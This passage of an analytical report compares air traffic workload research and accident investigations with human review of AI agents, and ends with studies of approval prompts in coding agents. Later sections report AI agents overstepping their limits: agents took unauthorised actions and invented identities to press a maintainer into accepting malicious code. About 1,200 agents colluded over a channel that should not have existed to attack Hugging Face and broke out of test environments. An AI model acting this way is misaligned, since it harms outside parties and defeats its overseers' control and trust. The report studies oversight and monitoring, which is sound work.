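These averages don't show that, in heavy traffic, the southern controller's workload jumped at the first rating after the corridor was handed over, then came down again. In the storms, workload fell for the southern controller, who had given airspace away, while the northern controller's ratings hardly changed.

Aircraft came too close together 12 times in the 96 runs. In heavy traffic this happened less often when the boundary moved, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Hadley and colleagues say they chose conditions in which a change should help. The observers who rated the controllers' performance had helped design the scenarios, which could have biased their ratings.

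### Three redesigns of increasing size

*A Human-in the Loop Exploration of the Dynamic Airspace Configuration Concept*, by Homola, Lee and colleagues, reports a May 2009 NASA test of larger and less predictable boundary changes. Three operations supervisors and a recently retired controller each handled one of four high-altitude sectors from Kansas City Center. Traffic built up to about 28 aircraft in two of the sectors, above the monitor alert parameter of 22, and stayed closer to that limit in the other two.

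The boundaries stayed fixed in four of the 16 one-hour runs and changed three times in each of the other 12. The controllers learned the new boundaries only three minutes before each change, when the outlines appeared on their screens.

Three algorithms generated the new sectors. The mildest moved thin slices of airspace between neighbouring sectors to even out a simplified form of dynamic density. The medium one drew sectors around clusters of flights. The most aggressive assembled sectors from hexagonal cells that followed the traffic, which gave the sectors jagged edges.

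| Average | No change | Mild | Medium | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace a sector gained at each change | – | 10% | 16% | 24% |
| Minutes above 22 aircraft | 14.6 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Handoffs per run | 476 | 500 | 514 | 522 |
| Recorded point-outs per run | 38 | 49 | 56 | 68 |
| Aircraft per run that entered a sector before its controller accepted them | 104 | 152 | 156 | 220 |
| Workload (1–7) | 4.40 | 4.85 | 5.02 | 5.45 |
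| Acceptability of the new boundaries (1–7) | – | 6.66 | 6.04 | 4.46 |

(A point-out is a warning to a neighbouring controller about an aircraft that will pass close to the boundary.)

As intended, the aggressive redesign shared the traffic more evenly and cut the time above the limit by 42%. But the average workload rating rose by a full point, whereas only moving work from busy controllers to less busy ones would have left it about the same. The differences between ratings also shrank, so that all four controllers reported a similarly high workload. For overload time, workload and late handoffs, the only clear statistical difference was between the aggressive redesign and no change.

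The late handoffs are the most worrying result. Controllers can normally have an aircraft circle until the next sector accepts it, but the simulation suspended that rule. Serious losses of separation did not rise consistently with the size of the boundary change. There was one under fixed boundaries, two under the mild redesign, five under the medium one and none under the aggressive one. Homola and colleagues examined each case and did not find that the boundary changes had caused any of them.

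The experiment did not isolate the effect of size. The algorithms also produced different shapes, and the researchers revised only the mild designs after controllers had commented on them. Some of the mild redesign's high acceptability may therefore come from human editing.

### Workload during a change and after it

Jung, Lee and colleagues used the same simulation for *Effect of Dynamic Sector Boundary Changes on Air Traffic Controllers*. They separated the minutes around a boundary change from the calmer period that followed, and compared each with the same minutes in runs without boundary changes.

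| Average workload (1–7) | Fixed boundaries | Changing boundaries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three minutes before a change to three minutes after | 4.38 | 5.12 | 16.9% |
| From five minutes after a change to five minutes before the next | 4.58 | 5.16 | 12.7% |

Workload was as high in the later period as during the change. The percentage increase is smaller for the later period only because the traffic at those times was also harder in the runs with fixed boundaries. Workload rose by 0.74 of a point during the change and 0.58 in the later period, on a scale from 1 to 7. Because that scale has no zero, the percentages don't measure how much extra work there was.

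During a change, the increase depended on how much airspace moved. The line that Jung and colleagues fitted to their 36 changes was

workload with the change ÷ workload without it = 0.97 + 0.0054 × percentage change in sector volume.

A 10% change in volume would raise the ratings by about 2%, and a 40% change by about 19%. The fitted line explained 41% of the variance. Larger changes in volume also meant more handoffs, and the two were so closely linked that the researchers could not tell which one made the controllers busier. They suggest separating the two effects with an experiment that moves boundaries when no aircraft are nearby.

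After a boundary change, workload was higher where the new boundaries lay closer to the points where traffic flows cross, and where more flights spent less than a minute in a sector. Zelinski and Lai explain why in *Comparing Methods for Dynamic Airspace Configuration*. A controller needs time to get to know a flight before it reaches a crossing. When a flight only clips the corner of a sector, controllers often arrange for it to skip that sector, which takes effort and doesn't help the flight.

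Jung and colleagues conclude that the new sectors were less well designed than the old ones. That is plausible, but neither feature explained more than a third of the variance. The controllers may also have still been learning the new layout, since they had only 15 to 30 minutes between changes. An experiment would need to keep each layout in place for several hours, or train controllers on it beforehand, to distinguish a bad design from an unfamiliar one.

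Zelinski and Lai turned these findings into measures of how complex a change is, such as the number of aircraft and the amount of airspace that change hands. They compared seven ways of designing sectors in a computer simulation with no controllers. Most reduced delays but made the changes more complex. Methods that ignored the existing sectors reduced delays the most and produced the most complex changes. Some planning algorithms now weigh the complexity of a change against its benefits.

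### What passengers and airlines gain

Managers who leave a boundary in place have to handle the excess traffic in some other way, so workload is only part of the comparison. *Benefits and Feasibility of the Flexible Airspace Management Concept*, by Lee, Brasil and colleagues (2011), compares the alternatives. In August 2010, four planners with experience as traffic coordinators or supervisors worked with eight recently retired controllers on 12 simulated runs. Storms pushed traffic into sectors that could not hold it all. In half of the conditions, the planners could only reroute aircraft. In the other half, they first chose new boundaries, then rerouted aircraft if sectors were still too full.

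With new boundaries, the planners rerouted an average of 65 aircraft per run instead of 93. Flights were lengthened by an average of 0.26 nautical miles instead of 2.05, which saved about 1,000 nautical miles over the roughly 575 flights in a run. The sectors also held 8% more aircraft on average. Safety was at least as good, with two minor losses of separation when boundaries changed, compared with four minor losses and one more serious one when they didn't. Controllers rated the procedure highly, but the published results do not compare their workload with and without the change. The benefits could therefore justify some added workload from moving boundaries, but the study does not show how much there was.

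A small European experiment found no increase in workload when sector boundaries moved. *Supporting Air Traffic Controllers During Sector Configuration Changes in Dynamic Airspace Configuration* (Karahasanovic, Nilsson and colleagues, 2019) describes one-hour sessions in which controllers from Milan handled two sector configuration changes. The medians of their average and peak workload ratings were the same as in sessions with fixed sectors, and the team's total workload was slightly lower at almost all times. However, the same controllers worked the same traffic in both conditions, so practice may have helped. One controller could not say whether the new method or growing confidence had made the difference.

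### The parts of the reallocation cost

These experiments measured some parts of the reallocation cost directly, but others have to be inferred from workload ratings and mistakes.

| Part of the cost | What researchers measured | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Totals per run, and handoffs that came late | How many the change itself caused, since the new sectors also had more crossings |
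| Briefing | Nothing beyond the length of the notice, which the researchers set | How much attention the briefing took from live traffic |
| Rebuilding a mental picture | Controllers' ratings of their own awareness | How long the picture stayed incomplete |
| Unfamiliar traffic patterns | Workload after the change, and features of the new sectors | How much of the extra workload came from unfamiliarity and how much from poor design |
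| Coordination | Telephone calls and point-outs | The full amount, because the NASA count missed spoken point-outs |

Two of these parts can partly offset each other. In the FAA's storm runs, moving the boundary required extra handoffs but removed about 20 telephone calls. A change is most likely to save at least as much work as it adds when it gives one person work that several people would otherwise have to coordinate.

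The least well measured effects of moving a boundary are probably the most important. Stein and colleagues report that en route controllers in the United States take about three years to qualify and generally learn at least six sectors. Much of what they learn is patterns. A controller who knows a route can handle its flights as one stream and will notice an aircraft that does something unusual. Controllers call their understanding of the traffic "the picture" and rely on it to predict what will happen next. A new boundary can disrupt the picture even when every aircraft stays on the same path, because the controller has to work out again which flights matter and whom to call about them.

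Familiarity would also explain why the FAA's results were so much better than NASA's, although the two experiments differed in many other ways. The FAA's controllers had learned a single change in advance, while NASA's met three new layouts an hour. American control centres already prefer to have controllers learn changes beforehand. For example, when a radar that serves part of Miami's airspace fails, Jacksonville's controllers take over a fixed block that their own radar covers. Stein and colleagues note that the two centres have agreed the procedure in writing, the maps are ready, and the Jacksonville controllers have qualified on the block before they work it. The controllers have therefore done most of the learning before the radar fails.

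Other research looks for ways to make sectors quicker to learn. An FAA simulation (2012) examined "generic" sectors, for which controllers could qualify more broadly. In *Generic Airspace Concepts and Research*, Mogford had controllers work familiar and unfamiliar sectors with a display that supplied the essential facts about each. *Competent, not Necessarily Confident* describes a simulation at Maastricht in which 17 controllers worked sectors they were not licensed for. Software had predicted from their experience which of those sectors they could handle.

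### Notice, preview and human editing

Controllers need notice of a boundary change so they can hand over aircraft and study the new layout. Two minutes was enough for the rehearsed change in the FAA experiment. NASA chose three minutes after trial runs, but Lee and colleagues later concluded that this had sometimes been too short and gave controllers five minutes in their own study. None of the main experiments compared different lengths of notice, so these figures are based on the judgement of participants and observers.

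More notice isn't always better. The Milan controllers got 15 minutes' notice, and some found the repeated reminders distracting when they were busy. They also postponed handoffs at those times and asked for changes to come when workload was low. A preview also works only if controllers look at it and can see all of it. One had zoomed in on part of the screen, did not see all of the new sector, and sent a flight to the wrong controller.

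The planners who choose the new boundaries need far more time. In the 2010 simulation, they wanted more than 30 minutes to find a good solution and thought three options would be better than the eight they had. They therefore need a forecast that reaches at least half an hour ahead, but the Fort Worth forecasts of dynamic density were already badly wrong at 20 minutes in one complex sector. If planners wait for a better forecast, they may have to make the change just as the controllers become too busy for it.

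Editing lets people correct a design before anyone has to work with it. Before the 2010 simulation, each planner adjusted a design made by an algorithm. They changed little and left some designs unchanged. The planners then agreed on one design, and a supervisor could object if the controllers were too busy. Lee and colleagues report that participants accepted the edited designs well, but they do not compare them with unedited ones, so they did not measure the benefit of editing.

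Lee and colleagues concluded from the 2009 experiment that changes involving several sectors should normally happen no more than once an hour because of the coordination they need. They allow for more frequent changes if traffic conditions require them.

### Limits of the experiments

The two NASA simulations assumed equipment that makes a boundary change easier. Every aircraft had data link, radio frequencies switched automatically, and software detected conflicts and suggested solutions. In the 2010 simulation, handoffs were automatic near a boundary and pilots did not have to check in with the new controller. Without this equipment, each aircraft that changed hands would require more work, so the NASA results probably understate how much work a boundary change takes with ordinary traffic. Both simulations also used high-altitude airspace, where most aircraft fly level.

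The samples were small. Jung and colleagues analysed 36 boundary changes, but all the ratings came from the same four people. The participants were also experienced, knew that the boundaries would move, and could not cause a real accident. Serious errors were too rare in all of the experiments to show whether moving boundaries affects safety. The experiments also did not test what happens when one controller takes on two positions, as one did in Washington before the midair collision of January 2025.

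### What a reviewer taking over AI agents would face

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so any lesson for reviewers is an inference. A reviewer who takes over an unfamiliar group of agents would very likely face three of the same difficulties as the controllers, who needed a briefing, had to rebuild their mental picture and had to deal with unfamiliar patterns. The reviewer has to find out what each agent is trying to do, what it has already done and how it normally behaves. If that takes three minutes per agent, taking over ten agents would take half an hour, which is enough time for 15 two-minute reviews.

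Handing off an agent should be easier if the new reviewer can take over between tasks. Reviewers would need to coordinate mainly when their agents share something, such as a database that both agents change. In that case, it may be worth giving both agents to one person.

A reviewer's lost awareness could be harder to detect than a controller's. When controllers in the NASA experiment fell behind, aircraft crossed boundaries without a completed handoff, and the software counted these crossings. A reviewer who does not yet understand an agent may approve a faulty action, which looks the same in the records as a correct approval. To measure how often this happens, an organisation could have a second person recheck a sample of decisions from the first half-hour after a takeover and compare the error rate with that of reviewers who already know the agents. It could also prepare a few fixed groupings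 of agents and train reviewers on them in advance, as Jacksonville does with Miami's airspace.

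## Investigations of accidents and incidents

Unlike the simulator experiments, accident investigations study real accidents. Investigators use recordings and interviews to work out what each person was attending to and why help didn't arrive in time. The case closest to the routing problem is the collision near Washington National Airport on January 29, 2025. An Army helicopter hit an airliner that was about to land, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. One controller was doing two jobs at the time, although colleagues in the building could have taken one of them.

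### One controller in two positions

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the control tower divided its work. A local controller handled airplanes taking off and landing, and a helicopter controller handled helicopters crossing the airport's airspace. An assistant helped the local controller watch the traffic. An operations supervisor decided when one person should cover both the local and helicopter positions.

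The tower combined the helicopter and local positions at 15:40 that day and kept them combined until the collision at 20:48. The positions had separate controllers for only about 1 hour and 20 minutes that day. Under the tower's procedures, the helicopter position "should normally be de-combined" from 10:00 to 21:30 on weekdays, but the supervisor could combine it with the local position after considering traffic, weather, staffing and a few other factors.

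*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026) shows that the rule for the position weakened from "must be open" in 2016 to "must normally be decombined" in 2023 and "should normally be decombined" in 2024. The tower also stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they combined the positions. Investigators never established why the positions were combined that afternoon.

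### Traffic in the last twenty minutes

The NTSB counted the aircraft on the controller's frequencies from radar and radio recordings.

| Time before the collision | Airplanes | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3½ minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 90 seconds | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The controller told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, which fits the first peak. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, who gave Congress the full analysis, explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the controller considered asking his supervisor for a second controller but decided against it because a helicopter left the airspace.

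He also said he would have asked if two more helicopters had arrived. He had set this trigger himself, and it wrongly counted only helicopters instead of all aircraft. Between seven minutes and 90 seconds before the collision, his traffic grew by one helicopter and three airplanes, so the total passed its earlier peak without meeting his condition.

The controller's radio transmissions rose from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes. In the last two minutes, he spent 72 seconds speaking and listening, which left 48 seconds of radio silence, or four seconds for each of the 12 aircraft. He had no contact with six of the aircraft in that time, though he was still responsible for them.

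By the final peak it was probably too late to split the positions. Someone on a break would have had to come to the control room, get a briefing and take over five helicopters in 90 seconds. Controllers had two minutes even for the rehearsed change in the FAA's simulator. An alert set at ten aircraft would have sounded at the first peak, 13 minutes before the collision, when there was still time to split the positions. One evening's counts don't show how often the same alert would have sounded on evenings when nothing went wrong.

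### Why nobody split the positions

Three qualified controllers and a trainee were on break that night, and the supervisor agreed that he had enough staff to separate the positions. He told investigators that combining them was "standard". He also said the tower had been working "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the accident, but the NTSB counted between three and five.

People in the same room judged the traffic very differently. On a scale from 1 to 5, the supervisor rated its complexity as 2, the controller as 3 or 4, and the assistant as 4. All three gave their ratings after the accident, which may have influenced them. Even so, the gap is a reason not to rely on one person to judge another's workload by eye.

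The supervisor had worked in various positions for more than four hours and had been supervising for nearly two and a half. Homendy cites simulator research in which people took longer to spot complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes on a task. The union agreement says that controllers should not work for more than two hours without a break, but it does not cover supervisors. The NTSB concluded that the supervisor was probably less alert than he should have been, and complacent. Its evidence is indirect, mainly the hours he had worked and the changes in traffic he did not notice.

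Combining the positions could be reasonable when few helicopters were flying. One controller told investigators that it removed the "back and forth" between two people and helped him see the whole situation. Moving a boundary similarly reduced coordination between controllers in the FAA's simulated storms. But with 12 aircraft on frequency, separating the positions would have given one controller seven airplanes and the other five helicopters. The NTSB concluded that the tower should have separated the positions, but said only that the helicopter crew "might have received" an earlier and more effective warning if it had.

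The supervisor had a list of factors to consider but no method for weighing them. According to Homendy, neither the tower's procedures nor the FAA's national documents gave supervisors a tool for identifying and ranking risks during a shift. There was also no guidance on when an overloaded controller should ask for relief.

An organisation could easily recreate this gap with AI agents. It might display every agent's risk score and every reviewer's queue, yet rely on the busiest reviewer to ask for help. That reviewer is badly placed to ask, because asking takes time and the load may be about to ease. It would be safer to bring in a second reviewer at a set load unless a supervisor records a reason not to. The supervisor would also need regular breaks.

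### The route, the pilots and the alarm

The NTSB's summary of the case, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, begins its list of causes with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to act on warnings about the danger, not with the combined positions. After a near miss at the same place in 2013, tower staff formed a working group, which proposed removing or moving the route. Soper reports that the FAA chose not to.

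The route's upper limit was 200 feet, but the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The Army had not ensured that its pilots knew how large their altimeters' errors could be. More controllers in the tower would not have changed the route or the altimeters. By the same logic, taking a dangerous permission away from an AI agent may be better than assigning someone to watch how the agent uses it.

Another main cause was too much reliance on visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to keep another aircraft in sight and stay clear of it so that the controller can attend to other traffic. The helicopter crew twice reported that they could see the airliner and asked for visual separation. A former manager estimated that the tower relied on pilots in this way "99% of the time". Because visual separation had worked so often, the controller had little reason to expect it to fail.

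An Army instructor who was not on the helicopter admitted to the NTSB that he had sometimes asked for visual separation before he could see the other aircraft, because controllers might otherwise have made him wait. He said he did this only when he knew that the traffic posed no danger. Nothing indicates that the accident crew did the same. But the instructor, who was under the controllers' supervision, had learned which answer would let him proceed, and this problem could be much larger with AI agents.

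The tower's automatic conflict alert came 26 seconds before the collision, when the helicopter and the airliner were 1.6 miles apart. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight and told them to pass behind it. The crew did not hear the words "pass behind that" because someone on the helicopter had briefly pressed a microphone switch. The NTSB concluded that the controller should have given both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as to turn or climb.

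Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that conflict alerts were common at this tower and looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. Investigators worried that controllers had become used to the alerts. Reviewers could likewise become used to escalations from AI agents if many are false alarms and the few serious cases look no different.

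### The risk tool that investigators recommended

The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop a risk assessment tool to help supervisors identify risks, reduce them and decide what to do. Homendy says supervisors should keep assessing the amount and complexity of the traffic, the controllers' experience, how long they have been in position, darkness and any other factors that matter locally. The proposed tool would consider the controllers as well as the traffic, whereas dynamic density covers only the traffic.

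On the night of the collision, such a tool would have had to combine darkness, steady helicopter traffic and arrivals that were closer together than the tower had requested. Controllers dealt with the close spacing by sending some airplanes to a second runway whose approach crossed the helicopter route.

The NTSB concluded that a tool would probably have helped the supervisor. This is expert judgement about one accident, because the NTSB did not propose a formula or test a prototype. The tool's usefulness would also depend heavily on where it got its data. A supervisor who believed that the tower had one helicopter at a time might have entered that into a checklist and got a reassuring result. Taking the counts directly from radar would avoid this problem.

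Two other recommendations address weaknesses that a tool would not fix. One would limit how long supervisors work without relief. The other would require every tower to log each time it combines another position with local control, and why.

### The LaGuardia collision

On March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck on the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The latest official findings, in the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), date from April 23, 2026. They are preliminary and do not name a cause.

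Here too, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, one controller was handling both the ground and the local frequency, because of another emergency. The truck had clearance to cross the runway, and continued onto it although the controller repeatedly told its crew to stop. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one of the two people in the truck did not realise that the call was for them until hearing "Truck 1, stop, stop, stop", when the truck was already on the runway.

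The airport's collision warning system gave no alert because the rescue vehicles lacked the transponders it needed to track them reliably. Monitoring of AI agents has a similar weakness. An agent that isn't connected to the scoring system gets no score, which can look the same on a display as having no risk.

### When every vehicle asks at once

Moving work between people helps only if someone has time to spare. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco at one point left 130,000 customers without electricity, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis needed help at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that cars had stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

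In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo confirms that requests for human help were part of the problem. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. The company reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog built up, and some of the delayed answers added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

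Waymo gives no figures for the number of requests, the staff available or the waiting times, but a simple example shows the mechanism. Suppose 50 agents each ask for one two-minute review an hour. Three reviewers can do 90 reviews an hour, so they are busy only 56% of the time. If a shared fault makes all 50 agents ask in the same minute, the last one waits more than half an hour. A staffing plan based on the average hour would not reveal this, because it treats requests as independent.

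Waymo eventually reduced the demand by pausing the service, directing its cars to pull over and bringing them back to depots in waves. Air traffic managers similarly reduce demand when they hold flights on the ground.

Waiting was harmful in this case because a car that stops to ask can block an ambulance. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance what each kind of agent should do when nobody answers. The safest choice may depend on how many other agents are waiting.

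Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but Waymo has not published how often the confirmations had prevented a mistake, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the change removes.

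### A malicious change that a person refused

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source program and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

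Like the maintainer, a student named Demir resisted. He had noticed the proposed change and warned the project that it was a trap, according to a Reuters interview in Carrier Management (2026). The agent denied it and brought in one of its invented identities to agree. Demir said the counterarguments made him second-guess himself. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

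Open-source projects normally require a maintainer to approve outside code before it goes in, so this change would have come up for review however harmless it looked. No risk score directed the maintainer to it. The incident is therefore better evidence for a compulsory check at a critical point than for routing by risk. It also shows that a reviewer may have to judge an action while the agent argues for it, a problem controllers do not face with aircraft.

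AISI's own monitoring was slower. The unauthorised activity began on July 25, 2026, and staff discovered it through a general security alert on July 28. They shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI thinks monitoring designed for the exercise could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner. It had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. Waymo had likewise kept a procedure from when it had fewer cars.

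### Agents that are dangerous together

In the AISI exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The same thing happened on a far larger scale at OpenAI in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

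According to METR, the agents together reached milestones that similar agents would probably not have reached alone. Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest. A monitor that scored each agent separately might have recorded their runs as ordinary failures. One agent was important largely because of what others did at its request. It sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

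Adding up individual risk scores can fail when steps that are each routine cause harm in combination. For example, one agent might update a supplier's bank details, a second approve an invoice and a third release the payment. If the new bank details are false, the three steps together send money to a thief, and a reviewer who sees only one of them has little reason to object.

A score for AI agents could include terms for agents that share accounts, change the same files or exchange messages, much as dynamic density includes terms for aircraft that are close together. But the agents in the OpenAI case used a channel that was not supposed to exist, so a score that covered only known connections would have missed it.

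The case does not prove that scores for single agents would have failed. Breaking into another company's systems is dangerous regardless of what other agents are doing, so good monitoring of individual agents might have caught it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards in the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is the company's own assessment after the event, and METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse the records.

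OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* dates one of these signs to late May, when teams saw misaligned activity and did not raise the alarm. This was more than a month before the attack, so a lack of time does not explain the failure to act. At OpenAI, as in the Washington tower, some people had noticed a problem, but the organisation did not change how it supervised the work.

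### How failure happens and how often

Investigators study events in which something went wrong, and seldom study the many days when the same arrangement worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Washington tower combined its positions on 90% of evenings. If combining them had no effect on risk, 90% of collisions would happen with the positions combined. If it tripled the risk, the share would be 96%. We cannot tell from a single collision which is true. The NTSB's case against combining the positions rests on its reconstruction of that evening. The reconstruction is strong evidence of how an overload can contribute to an accident, but it provides no estimate of how often this happens.

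The AISI figures look more like a rate, since ten of 122 runs is 8%. For Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model behind 17 of the 19 actions, the figure was nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Neither rate would apply to a company's agents, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and faulty instructions made the task seem impossible in some runs. The runs also influenced one another, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. METR's 1,200 agents came from a test with tens of thousands of agents, and many of those that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that OpenAI did not realise were impossible.

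To estimate how often these failures occur, an organisation needs records from ordinary days. It would have to log each reviewer's load, every decision to move agents or leave them in place, and the errors and near misses that followed. The log of combined positions that the NTSB wants from control towers would supply part of this for air traffic, if someone also recorded the amount of traffic each time.

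## Evidence on people who approve AI agents' actions

Experimenters can measure how often reviewers miss dangerous actions, which accident investigations can't do, by planting such actions and counting how many are approved. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026. Participants approved about six out of every seven dangerous commands.

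### One dangerous command per session

Before Claude Code runs a command, it can show the user a permission prompt and wait for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in a test environment, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a model decides whether each action may go ahead.

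The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six commands that the check allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
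| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone.

A second layer of review is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. These testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six of the 116 it missed (5.2%). If whether they refused a command had been unrelated to whether the check blocked it, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

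Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the command's position at random, and testers who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

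Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it does not explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Shorter sessions might have prevented the decline, but detection would still have been only about 17%.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment tested people who approve a stream of mostly routine commands. Under risk-based routing, reviewers would see only a few high-risk actions and know why each one was sent to them. The experiment did not test reviewers under these conditions, so the 13.6% figure may not apply to them.

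The testers also weren't doing their own work. People might look harder at a command that could delete their own files, although a deadline could have the opposite effect. Each session had only one planted danger, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after they catch one.

The detection rates also don't account for false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic does not report how often the check or the testers stopped safe commands in the experiment. At Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but Anthropic does not say how many of those blocks were justified.

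Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts Anthropic's argument that people cannot stay careful when they have to approve actions every few steps. He points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists hidden instructions planted by attackers. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

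### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone does not show that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people do engage with larger decisions, but a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch danger.

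Many users have also set Claude Code to ask for approval less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a program can do almost anything a command can. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

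Letting agents' actions through automatically can cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and even a reviewer with plenty of time could miss this.

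Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different work or habits. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer than it was if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in that mode.

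### Careful people who still click through

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, so general carelessness does not seem to be the cause. The code and the actions need separate attention, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code.

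Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices said they approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, so the survey does not show that awareness makes people careless. It gives a reason to doubt, though, that warning reviewers about the dangers will be enough. The respondents were volunteers reporting on their own behavior, and they may not remember how closely they looked.

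Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that software should not treat it as a stable preference. This matters for any organisation that builds its risk score from its reviewers' past decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, using reviewers' decisions as labels would have marked 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as acceptable.

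### Fewer prompts without better decisions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people decide better when an agent asks them less often. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as handling email and booking an airport ride. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

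The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, which included all seven that went too far, to people for a decision. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| | Asked about everything | Model chose what to ask | Participants' own rules |
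|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
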